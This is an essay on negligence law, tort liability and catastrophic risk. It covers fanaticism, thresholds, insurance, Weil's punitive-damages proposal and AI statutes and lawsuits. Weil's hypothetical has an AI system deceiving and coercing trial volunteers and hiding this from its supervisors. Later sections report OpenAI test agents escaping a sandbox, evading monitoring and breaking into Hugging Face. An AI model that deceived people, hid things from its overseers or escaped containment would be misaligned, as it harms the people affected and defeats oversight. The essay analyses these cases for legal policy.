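1. Each trade is an improvement, because a vast increase in the prize makes up for a very slight fall in its probability.
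2. If one option is better than a second, and the second is better than a third, then the first is better than the third.
3. The last ticket is therefore better than the first, although it will almost certainly be worthless.

Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject step 1 or step 2. Beckstead and Thomas call the three possible positions reckless, timid and non-transitive. On a reckless theory, one should accept the last ticket. On a timid theory, one should refuse some trade along the way, however much the devil adds to the prize. On a non-transitive theory, A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

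Beckstead and Thomas have a second argument for making each trade, even though timidity may look like the obvious choice, since the person could stop trading at some point. Suppose a raffle has a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives. Change the prize so that it saves 10,000 lives in 99 out of 100 winning cases and 999 in the remaining case. This is surely better. Then change the numbers to 100,000 and 998. After 1,000 such changes, the raffle has a 9.9% chance of saving an astronomical number of people, and the remaining winning case saves nobody. Every change was an improvement, so it was worth giving up a hundredth of the original chance for the larger prize, whereas a timid theory says that at some point such a trade is not worth making.

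The argument also works for harms. One certain death seems less bad than a 99.9% chance of ten deaths, which seems less bad than a 99.8% chance of 100. Repeating this step leads to the conclusion that a tiny probability of a large enough disaster is worse than one certain death, or even a million.

However, the argument works only if the number of deaths can grow without limit. If only the eight billion people now alive count, the deaths exceed the whole population after ten steps, while the probability is still 99%. For the probability to reach one in a billion before the deaths exceed the population, the deaths could rise by only about 0.11% each time the probability fell by 0.1%, and it is no longer obvious that each such step makes things worse. A court that caps the loss at the present population can therefore resist fanaticism without any threshold, but someone who counts an unlimited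 number of future people cannot.

### Wilkinson's defense

Wilkinson, in *In defence of fanaticism*, accepts the conclusion. In his main example, a donor can give $2,000 either to a charity that will certainly prevent one death from malaria or to research with a tiny chance of allowing infinitely many happy lives in the distant future. He argues that the research is the better choice, though he finds this counterintuitive.

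He puts little trust in that intuition because people handle small probabilities badly. In one study he cites, mock jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a one-in-100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a one-in-a-million chance. In another, many people thought an operation with a 1% risk of permanent harm was no worse than one with no risk. These findings give equal reason to distrust a juror's sense that a one-in-a-million chance is negligible and the sense that each of the devil's trades is worth taking.

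Wilkinson also presents a dilemma, which he states for gains but which is easier to apply to negligence when stated for losses. Suppose someone says that a one-in-a-billion chance of a disaster, however large, is never worse than the certainty of a broken leg. Would they say the same about the certainty of a scratch?

- If a large enough disaster at those odds is worse than a scratch, multiply both sides until the scratch is as bad as a broken leg. The ranking now reverses, although both harms have grown in the same proportion.
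- If no disaster at those odds is worse than even a scratch, there must be some point between one in a billion and certainty where a tiny difference in probability outweighs any difference in harm.

With a de minimis threshold of one in a million, that point is one in a million. A scratch with a probability just above the threshold then counts for more than human extinction with a probability just below it. Bounded utility leads to the first problem instead.

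His last argument, which he calls the Indology objection, concerns ancient India. Someone who wants to make the world as a whole better has to consider its total value, including events long ago whose value nobody knows. A guaranteed small benefit raises every possible total slightly, while a gamble has a tiny probability of raising the total enormously. If the uncertainty about the past is wide enough, the slight increase hardly changes the chance of reaching any given total, and the gamble raises that chance by more. The gamble is then better by a principle almost everyone accepts, that of preferring an option with at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value and a better chance of reaching some.

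Suppose the person could spend years studying the Indus Valley civilization and find out exactly how well its people lived. Whatever she learned, her uncertainty would be gone, and an opponent of fanaticism would then say that the safe option was at least as good after all. She therefore knows in advance that the research would change her mind, even though she cannot affect how those people lived, and Wilkinson finds this more absurd than fanaticism.

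This objection has much less force in negligence cases, because a judge compares only the cost of a precaution with the harm it would prevent. The judge does not have to estimate the total value of the universe, which would include the happiness of people in the Bronze Age.

*On two arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell 2021) examines the Indology objection and a related argument by Beckstead and Thomas. The principles behind such arguments contradict each other when a gamble has infinitely many possible outcomes. A defender can limit them to finite cases, but then has to explain why such general-sounding principles fail in infinite ones.

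Fanatics also face a problem of their own. In *Small Probabilities and High Stakes*, Tarsney (2026) develops it from the St. Petersburg paradox. A fanatic can construct a coin-tossing gamble that she prefers to every prize it could pay. Suppose she must choose between two such gambles. The second always pays a better prize than the first, but if she chooses it, she may exchange her prize, after seeing it, for a new gamble of the same kind that is slightly worse than the first. She knows she will always make the exchange, because she prefers the new gamble to any prize. She therefore takes the first gamble, even though choosing the second and keeping its prize would certainly have given her a better prize.

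Tarsney concludes that a range of attitudes to extreme risks are rational, and that only the most sweeping forms of fanaticism and of its opposite are not. Barrett, in *In Defence of Moderation*, opposes fanaticism more strongly and treats it as an apparent counterexample to any theory that implies it. If Tarsney is right, a legislature cannot work out from decision theory exactly how much weight to give a remote catastrophe, and has to choose the weight itself.

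### The case for a threshold

The simplest way to avoid fanaticism is to treat tiny probabilities as zero. The mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested this in 1714, and the naturalist Buffon later put the threshold at one in 10,000. The philosophers Nicholas Smith and Bradley Monton have defended the idea more recently, and Monton set his own threshold at about one in two quadrillion. Nearly all the published upper limits on the probability of a strangelet disaster at the RHIC collider are below Buffon's threshold, which would excuse running it, but none are below Monton's.

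Smith argues that people have limited time and cannot calculate probabilities exactly, so any rule they can follow must allow a margin of error. Everyone agrees that a person may ignore an outcome with zero probability, so with a margin of error she may also ignore one with a probability very close to zero.

Wilkinson replies that the rule about the margin needs a margin too, so a person who may ignore probabilities below one in a million may also ignore those below two in a million, then three, and so on until she may ignore everything. This seems too quick, since the law routinely draws sharp lines. A speed limit of 60 does not become 61 because speedometers are imprecise. But Smith's argument only excuses people who can't tell a small probability from zero, which does not include a company whose engineers have told it that the chance is one in two million. Wilkinson also notes that Smith's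 preferred version sets the threshold below the probability of the least likely outcome whenever the number of outcomes is finite, so it does not rule out fanaticism.

Monton argues from the fact that people live only once. Maximizing expected value works well for someone who makes the same kind of bet many times, because her average result will approach the expected value. But nobody lives long enough to expect to win a one-in-a-quadrillion bet. This is a fair point about a person gambling with her own life, but it is less convincing for a negligence rule, which applies to thousands of people over many years. Even if the risk each of them takes is negligible, together those risks can regularly kill people.

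Beckstead and Thomas object that any outcome can be divided into less probable ones. Suppose a dam has a one-in-10,000 chance of bursting during the year. The chance that it bursts in any given hour is about one in 88 million. If the owner may ignore probabilities below one in a million, the owner could ignore the risk in each of the year's 8,760 hours, and so ignore the whole danger.

They suggest a repair they call tail discounting. A decision-maker ranks all the possible outcomes from worst to best, sets aside the most extreme ones at each end until their combined probability reaches the threshold, and uses those only to break ties. The bursting dam now counts because the chances of a burst in each hour add up to one in 10,000. They do not endorse this view, but it prevents people from hiding a risk by describing it in more detail.

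### A thousand risks below the threshold

Tail discounting adds up the outcomes of a single choice, but not those of different people's choices. Suppose that 1,000 laboratories each run a different experiment, each with an independent 9 in 10 million chance of destroying humanity. If the law ignores risks below one in a million, every laboratory may go ahead.

Each experiment is harmless with probability 0.9999991. The probability that all 1,000 are harmless is 0.9999991^1000, or about 0.9991. The chance of a disaster is about 9 in 10,000, which is 900 times the threshold. The table continues the calculation and gives the expected loss if extinction is counted as a loss of $30 quadrillion.

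| Experiments | Chance of at least one disaster | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 in 10 million | $27 billion |
| 1,000 | 9 in 10,000 | $27 trillion |
| 100,000 | 8.6% | $2.6 quadrillion |
| 1 million | 59% | $18 quadrillion |

If each laboratory could remove its danger for $1 billion, the Hand formula would require every laboratory to do so. Together, the first 1,000 would spend $1 trillion to prevent an expected loss of $27 trillion. With the threshold, none would have to spend anything. Posner's reduced price for a life had the same defect.

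One way to fix the threshold is to apply it to the combined risk. But two of these experiments together exceed one in a million, so the first laboratory could go ahead and the second could not, although they are equally dangerous. Another way is to lower the threshold to one in a billion, so that the combined risk of 1,000 experiments would be no more than one in a million. This works only if someone knows how many experiments there will be. A company could also get around any threshold for single projects by dividing a large project among ten subsidiaries.

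Tarsney shows that the difficulty extends beyond separate activities. Real precautions usually make a small change to a risk that is not tiny, rather than eliminating a tiny one. For example, a better valve might lower the chance of an accident at a chemical plant from 1% to 0.99995%. The strict P in the Hand formula is this reduction, half in a million, so applying a threshold to P would mean ignoring the valve even though the chance of an accident is about 1%.

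Ignoring all such small differences leads to circular preferences. For example, a drum might hold a million tickets, all marked "safe," from which someone will draw one. A businessman offers the public $1 for every ticket he may change to "disaster." Each change raises the chance of disaster by only one in a million, so a public that ignores such changes will accept every offer. After a million trades it has $1 million and faces certain disaster, and it would gladly return to where it started. Tarsney proves that any fully general rule against fanaticism produces circles like this one, given only very weak assumptions about what makes outcomes better.

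A threshold is easier to defend as a way of saving courts' time. Trials are expensive, and hearing every claim of a one-in-a-billion danger would take up most of a judge's time. But this is a better reason to dismiss claims with weak evidence than claims about small risks. Because the argument behind an estimate may itself be wrong, laboratories and plaintiffs can rarely show whether the chance of a new kind of danger is above or below one in a billion. A judge may sensibly dismiss a claim with no evidence, but if both sides agree that the chance is 9 in 10 million, there is much less reason to treat it as zero.

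### How easily could the harm have happened?

Helmreich and Pritchard, in *Against the Odds*, propose a modal account of due care, which measures risk by how much the world would have to change for the harm to occur, rather than by its probability. A harm is close if it could happen in the ordinary course of events, and distant if something would first have to go badly wrong. Winning the lottery is very unlikely but close, because only the balls would have to fall differently. Hitting the winning home run in the next World Series is distant for most people, because much about their lives would have to be different.

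Helmreich and Pritchard are concerned with large organizations, which are certain to injure somebody however low they keep the odds. They imagine a bus company whose brakes fail in a kind of weather that affects at most one in 10,000 rides. Safer brakes would halve its profits, so the company passes the Hand test. Then its researchers announce a possible way to fix the brakes at no cost, and the board refuses to hear them. Helmreich and Pritchard argue that the company is plainly not taking care, even though the odds are the same as before.

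The Hand formula can handle this example. Listening to the researchers is almost no burden, and even a small chance that they are right would make it worthwhile, so the board is negligent under B < PL. Helmreich and Pritchard's example of a surgeon is more difficult. She takes a pill that keeps her far more alert but makes her black out for about two seconds a week. Her patients are safer overall, so taking the pill seems acceptable under the formula, yet a court would surely find her negligent if she blacked out and cut someone. Helmreich and Pritchard conclude that due care requires an effort to avoid harming each person, not just a good balance of harms and benefits.

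They apply the idea to two ways of improving the buses. The company could fit brakes that fail in half as many of the dangerous weather conditions, or a detector that senses those conditions and stops the bus safely. Suppose the detector breaks often enough that both options lead to the same number of accidents. Only the detector makes an accident more distant, because it would have to malfunction first. With the new brakes, an accident is still part of normal operation. The same reasoning rules out a snack that kills the one person in a million who has an undetectable gene, since nothing unusual has to happen when that person eats it.

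The modal account replaces probability with distance, which is a matter of degree, so courts can still weigh it against the burden of precautions and the severity of the harm. A lottery shows both the appeal and the drawback of this change. Suppose a machine draws six numbers from 49, and one particular combination sets off a device that kills everyone. The chance is about one in 14 million. A rule that ignored probabilities below one in a million would permit the draw, which seems monstrous. On the modal account the disaster is very close, since it needs only a different fall of the balls. The risk is also serious under the Hand formula, with an expected loss of about $2.1 billion if extinction is valued as a loss of $30 quadrillion.

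Now suppose the operator adds more balls until the chance of disaster is one in 14 trillion. The expected loss falls to about $2,100, but the disaster is as close as before, because the balls still only need to fall differently. Under the modal account, the operator gets no credit for making everyone a million times safer. Helmreich and Pritchard do not claim that due care in their sense is always the best policy. They acknowledge that lowering the odds may sometimes prevent more harm than making the harm more distant, which matters a great deal for catastrophes.

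The collider is harder to judge because it is either very safe or very risky in the modal sense, and physicists cannot say which without relying on the theories in dispute. If the laws of physics rule out dangerous strangelets and black holes, a disaster would require different laws, and hardly any possibility could be more distant. If the laws allow them, each collision may be like a lottery draw, and a disaster could happen with the machine working exactly as designed.

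Helmreich and Pritchard partly anticipate this difficulty. They hold that due care depends on what a person can consider at the time, and that she may not protect herself by refusing to investigate. A laboratory would meet their standard if it had checked carefully and reasonably expected no harm. But whether that expectation is reasonable depends on the probability that the laboratory's safety argument is wrong. The laboratory also has to decide how low that probability must be when everyone could die.

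## Can liability after the event deter a catastrophe?

The Hand formula identifies the precautions a company should take, but a company usually takes them to avoid owing damages. The workshop owner in the earlier example spent $200 on fire protection because she expected to pay for her neighbor's hay if she spent less. A company that doesn't expect to pay lacks this reason, and few companies could pay for a catastrophe.

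### The judgment-proof problem

A person or company that can't pay the damages a court would award is judgment-proof. In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), the economist Steven Shavell analyzed how being judgment-proof changes behavior.

Suppose a firm with $1 billion in assets runs a plant that has a one in 1,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion loss, and a $10 million precaution would remove the danger. The precaution prevents an expected loss of $1 billion, a hundred times its cost, so the firm is clearly negligent if it doesn't take the precaution. But the firm can't lose more than the $1 billion it owns, and a one in 1,000 chance of losing $1 billion is an expected loss of only $1 million. The firm therefore saves an expected $9 million by being negligent.

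| Firm's assets | Expected damages the precaution saves the firm | Worth $10 million to the firm? |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $1 million | No |
| $10 billion | $10 million | Break-even |
| $100 billion | $100 million | Yes |
| $1 trillion | $1 billion | Yes |

Even the firm with $100 billion would refuse a precaution that cost $200 million, although the precaution would be worth $1 billion to everyone else. Once a disaster is large enough to bankrupt a firm, its size also stops mattering to the firm. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* gives the example of an AI system that kills a million people, after which its maker would have no financial reason to care about any further harm.

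Negligence deters somewhat better than strict liability when the injurer can't pay for the full loss. Suppose the workshop owner has only $500 to lose. Under strict liability, spending $100 on care leaves her with a 71% chance of losing the $500, for a total expected cost of $454. Spending $200 would raise the total to $489, so she stops at $100, which is too little. Under negligence, spending $200 frees her from liability, so she spends it. In this example negligence produces the right amount of care if she has more than $200 to lose, while strict liability does so only if she has more than about $770. The firm that runs the plant has assets so far below the loss that neither rule would lead it to take enough care.

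If a disaster kills everyone, no court or claimant survives, so even the richest company pays nothing. Its staff would die too, which gives them some reason to be careful, but not nearly enough. Suppose a company has 1,000 staff who each value their life at $5 million, and the chance of disaster is one in a million. The expected loss from their own deaths is $5,000. The expected loss for six billion people, at the same value per life, is $30 billion.

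### Insurance, strict liability and regulation

One remedy is to make dangerous companies carry liability insurance. Because the insurer pays for accidents, it will charge more to a company that takes poor precautions. If the firm in the example had to carry $10 billion of cover, taking the precaution would lower a fair premium by $10 million and the firm's own expected losses by $1 million. These savings total slightly more than the precaution costs, so the firm would take it.

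The insurer can reward a precaution with a lower premium only if it can observe the precaution and knows how well it works. This is difficult for a kind of accident that has never happened. In *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (Filan, 2024), Weil says that policies also tend to stop at around $10 billion, which Filan calculates would pay for about 1,000 deaths at $10 million each. Beyond that limit, the insurer has no more reason than the firm to prevent further deaths.

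Strict liability addresses a different weakness, the difficulty of proving that a company was careless. American courts already apply it to abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting. The activity must be uncommon and pose a highly significant risk even when everyone takes reasonable care. Judges use the category sparingly. In *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid* (1990), a toxic chemical leaked from a rail car near Chicago, and Posner refused to hold the manufacturer strictly liable because ordinary care could have prevented the leak.

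Only a handful of companies train the most advanced AI systems, so training them is uncommon, though using them is not. To impose strict liability, a court would still have to accept that training is highly dangerous even when done carefully. Even then, strict liability would not increase the amount a firm could pay, so the firm with $1 billion would still face only $1 million in expected damages.

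Congress combined insurance with something close to strict liability in the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which covers nuclear power. Private insurers would insure a reactor for at most $60 million. A Brookhaven National Laboratory study that year estimated that the worst accident could kill 3,400 people and destroy $7 billion of property. Congress added $500 million of government insurance and capped liability at the combined $560 million, 8% of the study's estimate of property damage.

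The industry has since taken over most of the government's share. Each site carries $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all the country's reactors must contribute, and the maximum contribution is more than $150 million per reactor. This brings the total available to roughly $16 billion. After a major release of radiation, owners have to give up their main defenses, so victims don't need to prove negligence. Nobody is liable for damage above the cap, although Congress has promised to consider further help. The Supreme Court upheld a cap on liability in 1978.

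Price-Anderson is better at compensating victims than at deterring accidents. If a reactor caused a $1 trillion loss, its owner would pay a small part of the $16 billion, its competitors would pay most of it, and victims would bear the rest of the loss. But sharing the cost gives owners a reason to monitor each other, and after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 they set up an institute to inspect one another's plants. The size of the fund also depends on about 95 reactors sharing the cost. Five AI developers that each contributed $150 million would raise only $750 million.

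A regulator can fine the firm for omitting the $10 million precaution before anything goes wrong, so regulation works even when the firm couldn't pay for the disaster or when the danger is extinction. If inspectors catch half of such omissions, any fine above $20 million makes omitting the precaution more expensive, on average, than taking it, and a firm with $1 billion can pay a fine of that size.

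However, the regulator has to know what to require. Weil argues that nobody knows this for AI, not even the leading developers, so the law should give the companies a reason to find out. If a company thinks that releasing a system carries a one in a million chance of human extinction, he would like it to consider waiting six months for better safety tools. No specific rule would require that, but the company might consider it if it faced a large enough bill for the risk.

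### Weil's proposal for AI

Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposes making developers pay for the risk of a catastrophe before one happens, since afterward there may be no one left to collect damages. Courts sometimes award punitive damages on top of compensation, and Weil would use them in smaller accidents to charge the developer for the catastrophe it risked. He combines this with strict liability and compulsory insurance.

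*Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* (2024) explains why strict liability is needed. If nobody knows how to make a system safe, a victim may be unable to name a reasonable precaution that the developer failed to take. Courts don't count leaving the system unbuilt as a reasonable precaution, just as they don't count a driver's staying home.

*How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* (2024) gives an example of a smaller accident. An AI system is running a clinical trial of a risky drug and can't find enough volunteers honestly. Instead of telling its supervisors, it deceives and coerces people into taking part, and some of them fall ill and sue. The developer was lucky that the system revealed its faults while hurting only a few people. If releasing it also created a one in a million chance of human extinction, the developer should pay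 damages equal to one millionth of the loss from extinction, divided among the victims of related accidents.

Weil's formula for the punitive damages owed to one victim is:

S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

- N is the expected harm that nobody could ever collect, because it would exceed any insurance or leave no working courts.
- CP is the victim's ordinary compensation, and CT is the total harm the developer could expect to compensate. Their ratio is the victim's share.
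- EP measures how closely the victim's injury is related to the catastrophe. If the precautions that halve this kind of injury also halve the catastrophic risk, it is 1. If they cut that risk by only 10%, it is 0.2. EA is the average for all the injuries.

Suppose extinction is a loss of $30 quadrillion, so N is $30 billion. Suppose also that the system is expected to do $100 million of harm to patients by deceiving them and $200 million to hospitals through ordinary bookkeeping errors. Fixing the deception would greatly reduce the catastrophic risk, while fixing the bookkeeping errors would hardly affect it.

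| | Deceived patients | Hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harm that courts can compensate | $100 million | $200 million |
| Relation to the catastrophic risk (EP) | 1 | 0.1 |
| Punitive damages for each $1 million of harm | $250 million | $25 million |
| Total punitive damages | $25 billion | $5 billion |

The average relation, weighted by harm, is 0.4. A patient with a $1 million injury therefore receives $30 billion × 1/300 × 1/0.4, or $250 million. The two groups together receive $30 billion, which equals the expected loss from extinction. A developer that halved the extinction risk beforehand would save $15 billion, so it would have a reason to take every precaution the Hand formula requires. If it only corrected the bookkeeping errors, it would avoid compensating the hospitals, but its total bill for the catastrophic risk would not fall.

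A jury would have to estimate N as a reasonable developer would have estimated it when training or releasing the system. Knowing that the accident happened makes this difficult. The accident suggests the system was more dangerous than people thought, but the developer will probably withdraw the system as a result, so the remaining danger may be small. Weil wants juries to set aside both effects, though the accident may still be evidence of what the developer should have known.

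To get the figures, he suggests that outside testers describe the ways a system could cause a catastrophe. For each, they would estimate the chance that the system is capable of it and the chance that it would do it if capable, then multiply the two. If the chances are one in 100 and one in 10,000, the result is one in a million. The sum over all the listed catastrophes is a minimum estimate of the total risk, because testers will not think of everything.

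N also depends on how much insurance a company can buy. In the paper, Weil treats losses above $1 trillion as uninsurable, but he told Filan that courts should start with a lower limit and raise it for any company that proves it can buy more insurance. A developer with a $100 billion policy would pay ordinary compensation up to that amount, and punitive damages would account for the risk of anything worse.

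### Objections to the proposal

Existing law allows very little of this. Weil thinks courts could adopt strict liability on their own by classifying the training of unpredictable AI systems as abnormally dangerous. Punitive damages are harder because they require malice or recklessness, and judges can't drop that requirement for AI alone. Courts also can't announce a rule before a case reaches them, so if AI advanced very quickly, the first judgments might come too late to influence anyone. Weil would therefore prefer legislation.

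He also says there is no precedent for basing punitive damages on harm that never happened, which is slightly too strong. In *TXO Production Corp. v. Alliance Resources Corp.* (1993), the Supreme Court upheld punitive damages of $10 million where the actual loss was $19,000, partly because the defendant's scheme could have cost its victim far more. But in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Court explained that it had meant potential harm to the person suing. A deceived patient could thus cite the risk of her own death, but not the risk to the other eight billion people, which makes up nearly all of N. The Court has also said that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation, and in the example they are 250 times. Legislation could remove the malice requirement but not these constitutional limits.

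The arithmetic also has a weakness when accidents are uncertain. In the example, the developer is sure to cause some related accidents. Suppose instead that there is only a one in ten chance of any. The developer must then owe $300 billion if an accident occurs for its expected payment to be $30 billion. Weil's formula gives this result if CT is the harm expected in advance, as he defines it. But he also writes that estimating CT means finding out how much harm the system has actually done. On that reading, the developer would have a one in ten chance of owing $30 billion. Its expected payment would be $3 billion, a tenth of what it should be.

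If the chance of a related accident is one in 1,000, the award has to be $30 trillion, and the developer is judgment-proof again. In a reply to a reader, Weil agreed that his proposal would not work well if "warning shots," smaller accidents that precede a catastrophe, are rare or if developers expect them to be. He hopes that compulsory insurance would help, because a developer would have to convince a cautious insurer before training a system. But an insurer that expected no warning shots would have little reason to charge a high premium, and California, where several leading developers are based, doesn't allow insurance against punitive damages.

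Another reader worried that the threat of liability would lead developers to prevent only small accidents. Weil agreed that they might work hard to eliminate these warning shots without doing much to prevent a catastrophe. His formula reduces this temptation by charging developers most for injuries whose prevention would also make a catastrophe less likely. The temptation remains, though, because a developer with no related accidents pays nothing.

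Jurors would also have a difficult task under the proposal. Weil replies that they don't need to be accurate as long as their errors aren't consistently in one direction, because developers respond to the award they expect on average. That reply works for random errors, but not if jurors tend to give the size of the loss too little weight, as Jaeger's results suggest. Jaeger's participants were judging negligence, not setting damages, but jurors who were as insensitive to the size of a catastrophe would set N far too low.

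Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung think that tort law should mostly fill gaps until proper regulation arrives. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) replies that liability deals directly with the main problem, that developers endanger people who have no say. Weil doesn't oppose regulation, but wants any new law to state that victims can still sue. He argues convincingly that governments don't know which precautions to require, but his own proposal requires juries to know the probability of extinction, which seems at least as hard.

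Lawsuits cannaddress some of the danger. In a post for the Institute for Law & AI, Weil notes that a developer that advances the technology may push its rivals to hurry and take less care, and that courts could not sensibly hold that developer responsible for what its rivals then do.

### "Reasonable care" in AI statutes

California came close to writing the negligence standard into a law on catastrophic AI risk. Senate Bill 1047, which the legislature passed in August 2024, covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms," such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or a cyberattack causing at least $500 million in damage. An earlier draft required "reasonable assurance" of safety, which sounded more like a guarantee.

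The bill didn't mention the Hand formula, but it listed factors for a court to consider, including the quality of the developer's safety plan, whether the developer had followed it, and how it compared with similar companies' plans. None was conclusive, so a developer could not excuse itself by showing that its competitors were just as careless. Hand had taken the same view of the tugs without radios. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting that it singled out models by their size and cost, whether or not anyone used them for something dangerous.

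A year later Newsom signed a milder law, Senate Bill 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026. It requires large developers to publish a plan for handling catastrophic risks, follow it, and report serious incidents to the state, but it imposes no general duty of care. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. A developer that follows a weak plan has not necessarily broken this law, but a victim could still sue for ordinary negligence and use the plan as evidence of what the developer knew.

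Senate Bill 53's reporting rules are also narrow. A developer's loss of control over a model counts as a reportable incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the law did not require OpenAI to report the break-in.

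New York's RAISE Act changed in a similar way. The version legislators passed in June 2025 would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm, which a court could have interpreted by weighing burden against expected loss. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 only after legislators agreed to replace most of it with requirements like California's. From January 1, 2027, developers will have to publish their safety plans and report incidents within 72 hours, or face fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'* (Barmann, 2026) reported in mid-November 2026 that a comprehensive federal bill was still before Congress.

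### California's suit against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the Hugging Face break-in and similar incidents. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* describes an attack by hundreds of agents over about two and a half days. It adds that OpenAI has admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

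The suit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law and its law of public nuisance, and negligence is not among the claims on the complaint's title page. But much of the argument would suit a negligence case. Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and alleges that OpenAI omitted several precautions:

- It tested models that it knew to be dangerous in an environment with flaws they could exploit.
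- It did not monitor them properly. It missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped, and learned of the attack from Hugging Face days later.
- It left out or removed safeguards that it builds into its public models.
- It broke its own safety policies, and continued testing despite evidence that its security was too weak.

In a negligence case, California would also have to show what these precautions would have cost and how much each would have reduced the chance of an attack. Public nuisance requires a looser comparison, in which California courts ask whether the gravity of the harm outweighs the social usefulness of the conduct. They weigh the total harm and usefulness of the activity rather than the cost and benefit of one more precaution. OpenAI could argue that testing dangerous models is useful because it reveals their faults before release. That argument would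 be weaker under the Hand formula, because OpenAI could have run the same tests with better monitoring.

Barmann reports that OpenAI's spokesperson told reporters the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI developer has found. Developers can share a problem without all having failed to take precautions. If every developer's agents escape despite careful monitoring, that is some evidence that monitoring doesn't work well enough to count as the missing precaution.

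The penalties may not deter a company of OpenAI's size. The Unfair Competition Law allows up to $2,500 per violation. If a court counted each of 80 incidents once, the total would be at most $200,000, but it could be far higher if the court counted every customer whom OpenAI misled. The request for an injunction probably matters more, because an order to test safely doesn't depend on what OpenAI could pay after a disaster. In the same month, four nonprofit groups asked for an injunction against five AI companies, including OpenAI, in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026).

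Florida pleaded negligence when it sued OpenAI in June 2026. The complaint's ten claims include two for negligence and two for product liability, according to The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI*. The case concerns ChatGPT's effects on its users, including children, not agents escaping from a test.

The Hugging Face break-in resembles the smaller accidents in Weil's proposal. Hugging Face survived and could sue for its losses, and better containment and monitoring might also make a far worse escape less likely. Under Weil's formula, Hugging Face could therefore claim punitive damages for the catastrophe OpenAI risked. A jury would first have to decide how large that risk was when the tests began. The 80 other incidents would be evidence of how often OpenAI lost control, but not of how often losing control leads to catastrophe.

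## What rules have been proposed instead of the formula?

The Hand formula, like Weil's scheme for punitive damages, depends on a probability of catastrophe that a jury may have no way to estimate. It also treats a tiny chance of losing everyone as no worse than a steady loss with the same average, and it adds up losses regardless of how many people share them. Lawyers, economists and philosophers have proposed other rules to deal with these problems.

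To compare the rules, suppose a laboratory's experiments have a one in 10 million chance each year (Posner's guess for RHIC) of killing all six billion people on Earth. Closing the laboratory would give up research worth $2 billion a year. At $5 million a life, the expected loss from the experiments is $3 billion a year, so under the Hand formula the laboratory should close. A de minimis threshold of one in a million would let it stay open, and on the modal account the answer depends on how easily the accident could happen.

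### Maximin

Under the maximin rule, a person chooses the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. The rule needs no probabilities, so people can use it when they can't estimate the probabilities that the Hand formula requires. Economists call this situation Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight, who in 1921 distinguished measurable risks from unmeasurable uncertainties. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, gives the example of the chance that at least 100 million people will be alive in 10,000 years. Most people can say little more than that it lies between 0% and 100%. Sunstein considers it arbitrary to assume that every possibility is equally likely, since people have no reason to believe it.

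The worst outcome of running the laboratory is extinction, and the worst outcome of closing it is the loss of its research, so maximin requires closing it. Maximin would still require this if the research were worth $2 trillion a year, or if the chance of disaster were one in 10 quadrillion.

Few defenders of maximin would use it so freely. The political philosopher John Rawls recommended it when the person choosing has no reliable probabilities, cares very little about gaining more than the rule guarantees, and would find the worst outcomes of the other options hardly acceptable. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner turned these conditions into a rule for regulators. In his example, option A brings either $100 or a bullet, and option B brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Someone who knows nothing about the probabilities should choose B, because another $50 isn't worth the danger of being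 shot. The laboratory case fails the first condition because the probability is known, and it probably fails the second because $2 billion a year is a lot to give up.

Gardiner adds that the threat must be realistic. Sunstein points out that this is awkward, because anyone who dismisses a threat as unrealistic has already made a judgment about its probability.

Many economists object that only someone with an infinite aversion to risk would follow maximin. Such a person would refuse a 99.9999% chance of great wealth because of a 0.0001% chance of something terrible. Sunstein replies that the objection assumes known probabilities, which nobody has under Knightian uncertainty. Milton Friedman denied that such uncertainty exists, arguing that people's choices reveal the probabilities they assign to events. Sunstein answers that his two Labradors' choices do too, but that this doesn't mean the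 dogs never face uncertainty.

The cost of following the rule is a more serious objection. People hardly need maximin to justify a precaution that costs almost nothing, and they do care what they give up for an expensive one. Maximin would require regulators to ban a new technology that would bring net benefits of $2 billion a year at best and a net loss of $10 million at worst. Sunstein (2020), in *Maximin*, calls the rule "a terrible idea" for regulation in general, though attractive under certain conditions. He would first ask how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and how much people would lose by avoiding it. Regulators can often answer both questions roughly without knowing any probabilities.

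Experts may also be able to give a range for the probability. If they put the laboratory's yearly risk between one in 10 million and one in a million, the expected yearly loss is between $3 billion and $30 billion. Closing the laboratory costs less than either figure, so the decision is the same wherever the true probability falls in the range. But safety arguments in physics usually produce only an upper limit. The range then starts at zero, and the method gives an answer only if the precaution costs more than the expected loss at the upper limit.

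### The precautionary principle

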